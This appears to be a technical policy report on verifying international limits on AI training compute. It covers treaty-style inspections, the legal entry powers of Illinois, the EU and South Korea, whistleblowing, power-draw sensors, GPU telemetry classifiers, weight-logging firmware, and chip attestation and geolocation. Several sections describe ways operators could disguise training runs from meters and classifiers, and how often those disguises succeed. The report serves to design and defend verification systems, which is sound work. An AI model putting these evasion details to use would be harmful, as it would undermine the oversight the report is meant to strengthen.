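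A compute threshold could serve as the defined quantity for AI, but the deadline would be much shorter. If the operator of the 100,000-chip site put all its chips on one job, at the same speed as before, the job would pass the European threshold in under three days and the American one in 29 days. Monthly visits would usually come too late to stop a run from passing the European threshold, but they could deter one if the evidence survived until the next visit.

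Inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, are closer to what AI inspectors might do. The treaty allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles, counted the nuclear weapons on bombers and checked that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons as promised. An earlier treaty, START I, also allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Negotiators bargain hard over the number of inspections, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many to allow under a ban on underground nuclear tests.

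New START shows that rivals will let each other's inspectors count their most sensitive hardware a few times a year under narrow rules. It also shows how easily such inspections can end. The United States and Russia stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Counting is less useful for chips than for warheads. New START limited the number of deployed warheads, so an accurate count could show whether a side had broken that limit. AI chips are usually legal, and a violation depends on how somebody uses them. Nuclear work also leaves particles of enriched uranium that IAEA inspectors can find by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust, even long after the work has stopped. A training run leaves no comparable trace. There are also far more chips to count. New START allowed each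 side 1,550 deployed warheads, while the Indiana site alone had about 500,000 chips in October 2025.

A state may refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the regime's security apparatus to foreign enemies. The forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could treat refusal as proof of a violation, but that conclusion would have been wrong in Iraq. A military that runs AI chips at secret sites may have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

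### Who has the right to enter today

Existing laws let outsiders read documents, enter offices or test models, but none of those described here sets up routine visits to count AI chips.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and model reports. The audits are based on documents, and the Act doesn't mention data centres or chip counts. Auditors must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though it may not make payment depend on the findings.

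Illinois officials will see less than the auditor because the developer sends them a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted one. The audit applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that understated its training compute could avoid it.

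The European Commission's inspection powers depend on whether it is examining an AI model or a product built on one. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes a 2026 amendment that lets the Commission's AI Office carry out "all necessary remote or on-site inspections". The amendment came into force on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office could inspect a company's chatbot that runs on the company's own model, but this power doesn't clearly extend to the cluster where the company is training its next model.

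The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and then order changes to it or its withdrawal. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request source code, weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers are intrusive, but they are meant for testing the model, not for accounting for a site's chips.

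The AI Office's first formal step against model providers, in August 2026, was to send written requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation to expand the supervisory staff for general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

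South Korea is the only one of these jurisdictions whose power to enter premises explicitly covers duties triggered by training compute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, Article 40 allows the science ministry to investigate suspected breaches on site, including breaches of the safety duties for systems above the compute threshold. The newspaper Asia Economy reports that officials can enter AI companies' offices and examine ledgers and documents. The ministry added the article on the day of a committee meeting in November 2024, saying it was for problems such as deepfake crimes, and lawmakers reportedly passed it without much discussion. The US International Trade Administration reports that investigations are generally on hold for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

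The Illinois Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Korean limit is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Neither fine would deter a company from a secret run worth $1 billion, even if detection were certain. The European limit is 3% of worldwide turnover, which Christoph calculates would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A one-in-ten chance of such a fine could deter a violation that would gain the company up to about €900 million.

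US export controls rely on the buyer's consent. In 2024 BIS opened a program in which foreign data centres could apply for approval to receive controlled chips. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the conditions might include on-site inspections by US officials to check compliance, new security requirements and a ban on certain people entering. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, admission required approval from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The US can obtain access in other countries this way because it controls chips their data centres want, but it has no such leverage over a site that already has enough chips or can buy them elsewhere.

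The State Department already checks buyers of American defence equipment through its Blue Lantern program. Wasil and colleagues propose it as a model for tracking AI chips, because officials can check a buyer before granting a licence, before the goods ship and after delivery.

### Readiness and labour

Scher and Thiergart rate inspections, in which inspectors visit sites to count chips and install cameras, as one of the few methods that verifiers could use immediately. They expect most other methods to need years of research. On Ansari's scale for hardware, which runs from "currently deployable" to "speculative", cloud billing records and rough power monitoring are deployable now, but counting operations inside the chip "requires R&D" because no working prototype exists. Inspections could therefore begin before the tools that would make them most informative are ready. Similarly, Harack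 and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

Scher and Thiergart also think that greater access can often substitute for missing technology, but this takes many staff. If opening a server and testing one chip takes half an hour, a team of ten could examine 300 chips in two working days, but would need almost four weeks for 3,000. If a typical visit takes ten people five days, four visits a year to each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would require about 90 full-time inspectors. That number is affordable, though the inspectors would need unusual skills. Covering the roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW that existed in 2024 would take about 450 inspectors, and many more if cheats moved their work to small sites.

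The three-day calculation above suggests how much an operator could do between visits. Resident inspectors would close this gap, but they would require many staff and make secrets much harder to protect. Meters and cameras could cover it more cheaply if the verifier trusted their readings, and inspectors would then visit mainly to check the instruments.

### What the staff know

People who work at a site may remember what its chips were doing last month. Whistleblower programs and interviews both have precedents, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either is.

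The sampling formula can be used to estimate roughly how the chance of a report depends on the number of people who know about a secret project. If a project had 287 staff, the number named in GPT-4's credits, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 20 staff it would be 18%. Real chances aren't independent, since a cheat would choose loyal staff and frighten the rest, so both figures are probably too high for a project run by a state.

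Financial rewards can encourage reporting. Under a US program for financial fraud, whistleblowers receive 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. The Illinois and Korean fines are too small to support rewards on that scale. A 30% share of the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation would be $300,000.

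An employer hiding a violation could also block its staff from contacting the verifier. To get around this, Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews. If inspectors talk to many employees on every visit, one who reports a violation doesn't stand out. Interviewers can also compare accounts, which makes lying harder because several people have to remember the same false story about what the servers were doing. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that others could abuse the technology.

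The Illinois Act protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to DLA Piper, California's law has similar whistleblower protections and New York's does not. The Illinois protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Technicians who install servers would be more likely to notice an undeclared server hall, but they would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

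## Physical sensors in the data centre

The best-studied sensors that inspectors could leave in a data centre measure the electricity going into the chips. Researchers have mostly tested whether such a sensor, which belongs to the verifier and does not rely on the operator's software, can show that a set of chips is training a model.

### The rhythm of training

A large training run is visible in a data centre's electricity use because its chips alternate in unison between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern as a high-power phase that fills 55–80% of each cycle, followed by a fall in consumption of about 30%. Jensen and colleagues report a much steeper fall for an H100 chip, about 80% within milliseconds.

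The rhythm remains at the scale of a whole site because swings that happen together add up. If 10,000 chips each vary their power draw by 100 watts in step, the total varies by 1 megawatt. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by about 10 kilowatts. Chips that serve customers are closer to the second case because they have no shared rhythm.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, ran jobs on up to 64 H100s at a US national laboratory and recorded the chips' power draw ten times a second. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion weights and trained an image generator. In both cases the variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the chips work in step. They took their readings from the processors' built-in counters, so the experiment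 did not test an outside sensor.

The electricity grid also provides some evidence. According to Ko and Zhu, grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the swings at up to hundreds of megawatts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the power also flickers 5 to 30 times a second during the high-power phase of some runs.

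### Where to put the sensor

A verifier can measure electricity anywhere between the grid and the chip. To give an idea of how many sensors each choice would take, the counts below use figures from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed description of one Meta site. The site draws 150 MW and has about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings. Each building has four halls, each hall has three main switchboards, and the switchboards feed smaller panels that supply racks of 36 chips.

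| Position | Sensors needed | What the readings show | Who must grant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip's power cable | About 83,000 | Separate stages of one training step | The operator, which must open every server |
| Each rack | About 2,300 | The combined rhythm of 36 chips | The operator, which must admit staff to the server halls |
| Each main switchboard | 60 | The rhythm of about 1,400 chips, mixed with cooling and other equipment | The operator, which must admit staff to the electrical rooms |
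| The site's supply | One or a few | The rhythm of the whole site, with all its jobs mixed together | The operator or the electricity company |

A sensor on the chip's cable provides the most detail, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority that installed it would probably need to monitor it continuously on site. A meter on the site's supply would be far less intrusive. Its coarse readings could help, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, because states that fear losing commercial secrets may accept an instrument that reveals little. According to the report, outside measurements should also withstand some kinds of tampering better than evidence from an operator's own hardware.

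The verifier would probably have to bring its own meters. The power supplies in Meta's racks overstate consumption. They also average their readings over one second and log them every few seconds, which removes most of any fluctuation in power draw that repeats every second. An oscilloscope on a rack's power input was more accurate, but Ardestani and colleagues considered it too intrusive to use across the whole site.

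One compromise is to meter every switchboard and fit probes to a random sample of chips. As with inspections, about 300 probes would be enough to find a hidden run that uses 1% of the site. The operator would know which chips had probes, so the verifier would have to move the probes often and without warning.

Treaty proposals treat sensors as one source of evidence among several. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and says that monitoring a site from its perimeter can give "some clues about operations". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) combines power measurements with inspectors, cameras, security features in the chips and repeat runs of declared work, and proposes switching the hardware off where doubt remains.

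### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the closest position by fitting a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that picks up the magnetic field from changes in current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They took 10 million readings a second.

The recordings covered seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning, a lighter kind that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, and a kind that processes several batches before each update. They also covered 25 other conditions, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip. Each condition was recorded ten times for five seconds, making 930 recordings in all.

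Software calculated 30 features from each recording, mostly describing how the signal's energy was spread across frequencies. None depended on the overall size of the current. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on models it had not been trained on, and it was right 97% of the time. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

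The optimiser's update reveals that a chip is training because the chip briefly draws less current. This probably happens because memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic does. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings 256-fold, the classifier was still right about 95% of the time, so a much simpler instrument might be good enough.

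They then recorded 680 attempts to disguise training as inference, using four methods. A classifier that had learned only from honest recordings caught 30–100% of the disguised training, depending on the method and model. When tested on each method after also learning from the other three, it caught at least 99% of the training under every method except the hardest, where it caught 48–88%. An additional rule raised detection under that method to at least 98%. Disguising the training also cut its speed by 28–69%, so a run that normally takes 90 days would take between four and ten months.

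These results come from one chip. Each model fitted into its memory, so the recordings contain none of the communication between chips that dominates the signal at larger scale. All the training was fine-tuning of existing models, and the inference runs only processed prompts, without the word-by-word generation that takes up much of a chatbot's work. Gargiulo and Kulp caution that nobody has shown that the classifier works on other devices or chip designs.

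### A check against declared work

Tom Kimpson's November 2026 follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, addresses some of these limits. Kimpson used the same kind of probe to record 23.4 hours of current from an H200, and included text generation as well as prompt processing. Kimpson also rebuilt the earlier classifier and tested it on 300 new recordings. It scored 0.933 on a measure that gives equal weight to training, inference and other work, compared with 0.955 in the original study. This is a partial replication, because the chip was the same model, the same engineering company hosted both experiments, and Kimpson's language model had only 168 million weights.

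Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier has to learn what forbidden work looks like, but in the main experiment Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of work the operator had declared, in this case inference and idle time, and flagged anything different. It examined current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five successive windows.

Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The detector caught all of them, typically three seconds after the training began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, probes on all 83,000 chips at Meta's site would produce more than 200,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but the verifier would clearly have to ignore alarms from only a few chips. That would be acceptable because a 90-day run at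 the European threshold would occupy about 3,200 chips at the speeds used earlier.

This approach depends on an accurate reference recording, and the verifier needs temporary access to the operator's chips to make one. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would soon notice that mistake, but a reference corrupted by the operator would be more dangerous, because the detector could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. A verifier can test the detector by running known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption. Operators would also have to let the verifier record each new service before launch, or the detector would flag it as a violation.

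### A meter on the whole site

Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham had studied the other end of the power supply a month earlier. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated a data centre with Ko and Zhu's model of training power and their own model of inference. In one version, a single training run took 90% of the computing power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the other, inference replaced the large run.

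The pace of real training drifts, which makes runs hard to detect by looking for one frequency that stands out. Overheated chips and congested networks can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. In the simulation, a fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady pace but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

To follow a drifting tone, Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works in five steps.

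1. Cut five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Compare each strength with the frame's median and take the logarithm. A typical frequency scores 0, and one that is 20 times as strong scores about 3.
4. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The path collects the scores of the frequencies it passes through and loses one point for every step up or down between frames.
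5. Average the path's total over the frames and report training if the result is above a set threshold.

The penalty in the fourth step lets the method follow the training rhythm without following random noise. Suppose the rhythm moves to the next frequency and has a score of 3 there. A path that moves with it gains 3 and loses 1, while a path that stays at the old frequency gains nothing. Noise also has peaks, but they jump around, so a path that followed them would lose most of what it gained. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, and the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

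Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated sites without a large training run would trigger it. The tracker then detected every run with no or moderate drift, and 96% of those with the most drift. These figures are for operators who were not trying to hide.

The meter can be quite simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second or one-second averages, detection falls to about a third, so the readings from Meta's racks would not be good enough. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before it takes a reading. Many meters do, and they would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range of frequencies.

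With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, the tracker would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, because a day contains 288 windows. For longer observation, Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from successive windows into a running score and raised an alarm only when the score was very unlikely for such a site. This produced three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

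They also tested eight methods of hiding training from the meter, each at several strengths. The tracker detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows for 43 of the 46 combinations of method and strength. The most evasive method hid training in 73% of windows. Over a full day, the combined test detected 87% of runs that used this method, but it would probably miss most of the remaining 13% however long it ran.

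Hiding this way makes the model learn less from each operation, though the chips run just as fast. In an experiment with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. If that held at full scale, the 16,000-chip run in the earlier example would take about 174 days instead of 90. Another strategy needed 267% more compute, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. The model in these experiments had only 30 million weights, so the extra compute needed to hide a frontier run could be quite different.

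### Other loads that look like training

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power use, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a program that repeats a heavy calculation, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. Three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker each labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

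Taking more readings per second wouldn't solve this, because one of the five loads was a program that runs every stage of training and then discards the result. It draws power exactly as training does, so no analysis of the power readings could separate the two. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would have the same difficulty, because the program also runs the optimiser's update.

Such false alarms would mostly burden honest operators. A company that processes documents overnight in large regular batches might set off the alarm every night. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of the hums their own equipment makes and ignore signals that match. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could do the same for each site, though it would need access to the equipment to compile the list, and an operator who knew what was on the list could exploit it.

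Even a correct alarm may be triggered by legal training. If a site has permission to fine-tune small models, the tracker will detect the rhythm of that training too, and the verifier will need other evidence to tell whose run it is, what it is for and whether it is above the compute threshold.

### Sites that smooth their power

Real sites may show less of a rhythm than the simulated ones, even when operators aren't trying to hide training. Large power swings can destabilise the grid and damage electrical equipment, so operators have started removing them. Meta did this with software on a cluster the size of a whole site, which reduced performance by less than 3%. According to Ardestani and colleagues, the pulses from training disappeared completely. Jensen and colleagues designed a power supply for racks that spreads each sudden change over 30 seconds or more. A meter outside a site with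 such racks would show only slow changes while tens of thousands of chips trained a model.

The verifier can get around some kinds of smoothing by moving the meter. If a battery evens out the load, Kimpson and colleagues would measure between the battery and the chips, or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the battery is inside the rack, the meter has to be there too. Moving the meter closer wouldn't reveal the pulses at Meta's site, because the software evens out the load at the chips themselves. A probe on a chip's cable might still pick up the optimiser's update there, but neither chip study tested that.

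A missing rhythm is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training. A site meter would be more useful if an agreement also restricted smoothing or required data-centre operators to declare it, but grid operators have good reasons to want smoothing. Better evidence would come from a large site with an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips in this way, but in October 2026 they did not yet have the equipment. Data from commercial sites are scarce because, as Vercellino and colleagues note, the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their power use.

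### How much computing a meter can rule out

Compute accounting needs an estimate of how much work a site did, and electricity use gives only a rough one. To find out how rough, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple balance:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The meter measures only total electricity use. The energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Measured energy use on an Nvidia A100 varied 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

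Declaring and verifying the precision narrows the range for 16-bit work to a factor of two. Even then, the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use lower-precision operations, which run faster. This is a worst case that a real cheat might not achieve. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of an honest run while performing hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

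The limit falls as the verifier learns more or assumes more.

| What the verifier has, in addition to the row above | Largest hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity |
|---|---|
| A power meter and a checked declaration of precision | 1.16 |
| A repeat run of the declared work on its own chips, with the operator's clock speed known | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model tests | 0.071 |
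| An assumption that the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

Even the best-case error of 5.9% is large at a big site. The 100,000-chip site used in earlier examples could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed, and 5.9% of that is 4.6 × 10²⁵, more than four times the European threshold. This is only an indication of scale, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips of an older type and do not extend the result to whole sites. But it does show that electricity readings are too inaccurate for compute accounting at large sites.

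The second row of the table also depends on the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet obtain. Without it, repeating the declared work hardly helps, and the limit stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed from the circuits' radio emissions, the operator could agree to lock the clocks, or the chip could report its speed in a signed message that the operator can't alter. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is ready to use.

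## Monitoring software on the chips

An AI chip already measures its own clock speed, power draw, temperature and memory use. Software can collect these readings from every chip at a site without anyone opening a server. With changes to the firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, it could also record traces of the chip's work. Unlike the verifier's own meters, this software runs on machines the operator controls.

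### Telemetry, logging and attestation

Monitoring software gives a verifier three kinds of evidence. Telemetry readings show how hard a chip is working. Logs record some information about what the chip ran, in a form that can be checked later. Attestations are statements about the chip's identity, software or location, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it.

If a drug company rents 1,000 chips to train a protein model, telemetry might show that the chips ran near full power for nine days with their memory almost full. A log might contain a fingerprint of the model's weights from the fourth day, which a verifier could later match to that model and no other. Attestation might confirm that the chips were genuine, ran approved firmware and were in the country where the seller had shipped them.

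A verifier can use a log to determine whether chips trained a model and which one, but only if attestation confirms that approved firmware wrote the log. Telemetry alone isn't enough to identify the model, and confirming a chip's identity doesn't establish whether it trained anything.

### Shavit's design

Shavit's 2023 framework, the founding proposal in this field, is built around logging. In a large training run, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights and updates it at every step. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy its piece of the weights to the operator's own storage and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and nobody could feasibly construct other data with the same hash.

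The firmware would store the hash in memory that no other software can write to. Or it could sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and the chip would resume only when the server confirmed receipt. The weights would stay with the operator.

Inspectors cannot tell from a hash of one piece of a model whether the training broke a rule, so the operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the operator for the matching transcripts. Once a separate procedure has proved a transcript genuine, the verifier can use it to work out how many operations the run took and what kind of data it used. The verifier could also test the finished model. The operator would submit the transcript in hashed form, so the inspectors would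 not have to read the company's data.

The snapshots can be rare. If they come at random at an average rate of *f* per day, then

chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot in *T* days = 1 − e^(−*fT*)

Shavit's calculations use one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a chip that takes part in a run for 30 days a 95% chance of holding at least one. With one snapshot every 30 days, the chance would fall to 63%.

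More frequent snapshots would slow training, because the other chips may have to wait while one saves its weights. On the 16,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples, one snapshot per chip every ten days means 1,600 snapshots a day. If each took one second and held up the whole cluster, the run would lose about 2% of its time.

Snapshots from before a run reaches the compute threshold aren't evidence of a violation, since the operator could have stopped there, so a run that ends just above the threshold would leave almost no useful evidence. Shavit's system therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. To enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a verifier would have to set the system to 5 × 10²⁴.

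The design also needs a chip register, because an operator could otherwise train on chips that inspectors never sample. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover a world stock of 10 million chips and catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations, compared with the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Which parts exist

Some chips already accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Shavit points out that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Attestation of a chip's identity and firmware is also commercially available, but only for recent chips.

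The weight-logging firmware was only a design in 2023, and Shavit listed several problems engineers would have to solve. One is that training programs store weights in different parts of a chip's memory, so the firmware has to find them. To solve this, the operator could have its code checked and signed in advance, much as iPhones run only approved apps, but that is more intrusive.

AI chips also run other heavy computing, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish training from this work. Until someone found one, the verifier would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the operator had agreed to have monitored.

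### A test of ordinary telemetry

Researchers have since made progress on recognising training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs have offered for many generations. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and traffic to and from the host computer. Software collected them once a second without slowing the chips. An earlier system, WAVE, used much more detailed measurements that made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

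Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The chips were training models in 867 runs, running inference in 352, and idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering, in 185. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised what the chips were doing.

Their classifier was a random forest, the same type that Gargiulo and Kulp used on electrical recordings. It classified 30 seconds of readings at a time with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

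The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time. It had to be trained on a variety of chips, because a classifier trained on one consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Verifiers might therefore not need to make new recordings for each new chip model.

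To test resistance to cheating, the researchers went through five rounds of devising disguises and retraining the classifier. It caught every run that used a disguise it had been trained on, but was less consistent on unfamiliar ones. In the fifth round, the evader knew how the previous version of the classifier worked, and the retrained version caught between 43% and 87% of training under disguises it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari compare the evader's knowledge to that of a developer who has stolen the regulator's software. A regulator would have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

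Disguised training was much easier to catch when it used several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because large models always need many chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to remain a useful signal, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text. But Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varies widely on a single chip, which weakens this argument.

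### Why most single alarms would be false

A classifier that is right 98.2% of the time would still produce mostly false alarms if hidden training were rare. If one chip in 1,000 were secretly training at any given moment, 100 of every 100,000 thirty-second windows would contain hidden training, and the classifier would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 99,900, or about 3,057. Only about 3% of the 3,156 alarms would be real.

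| Share of windows with hidden training | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

In the experiment, about 97% of the alarms were correct, but more than 60% of the recorded runs were training. A regulator looking for a rare violation can't expect such a high share of its alarms to be correct.

The verifier can become more certain by waiting for more evidence. If the errors in successive windows were independent, each alarm would multiply the odds that a chip is training by 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32. In the example, one alarm would raise the probability from 0.1% to 3%, a second to 51% and a third to 97%, so 90 seconds of readings would be enough to identify a suspicious chip.

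The errors probably aren't independent, because an innocent job that resembles training is likely to keep resembling it all day. In the worst case, all the errors would come from such jobs, and an honest site with 100,000 chips would have about 3,060 that appeared to be training continuously. That is nearly as many as the roughly 3,200 chips a real 90-day run at the European threshold would take.

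The verifier therefore also has to consider alarms from many chips together. Three thousand flagged chips scattered among hundreds of customers' jobs would be weak evidence of a large run. If the same number were wired together and had started at the same time, the verifier would have good reason to ask for the job's records.

The classifier outputs a probability of training, so a verifier can also choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret runs to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers. The 3.06% rate applies to one choice of threshold.

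### How a chip proves its identity

The most widely available attestation software for AI chips is probably Nvidia's, which is part of a service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 and presents it mainly as a maintenance tool for finding overheating or faulty GPUs. According to Nvidia, a small program on the customer's servers sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud. The program is open source, so owners can see what it collects, and it can't change a chip's settings.

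For attestation, the program requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values for genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or whenever the customer requests one.

Passing attestation shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but not what the chip was computing. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

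### How a chip proves its location

Location checks use the time that a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in southern China, more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, couldn't answer a server there in less than 15 milliseconds. If several servers time the chip's replies, it must be in the area that is within range of all of them. The chip signs its replies because another computer nearby could otherwise answer in its place.

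Congested networks and slow equipment delay replies, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It found that the best approach was to use timed messages and send inspectors to investigate suspicious results. This was more robust than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail chips in, and it would become cheaper than inspections alone as the number of chips grew.

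CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that people debating the method have given too little attention to its shortcomings. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Timing also can't show who is using a chip, so a customer in a restricted country could rent one that never leaves its approved building.

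A central operator would need to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has been sold several times. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for this and having a government-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS, the US export-control agency, decides whether to require any of them.

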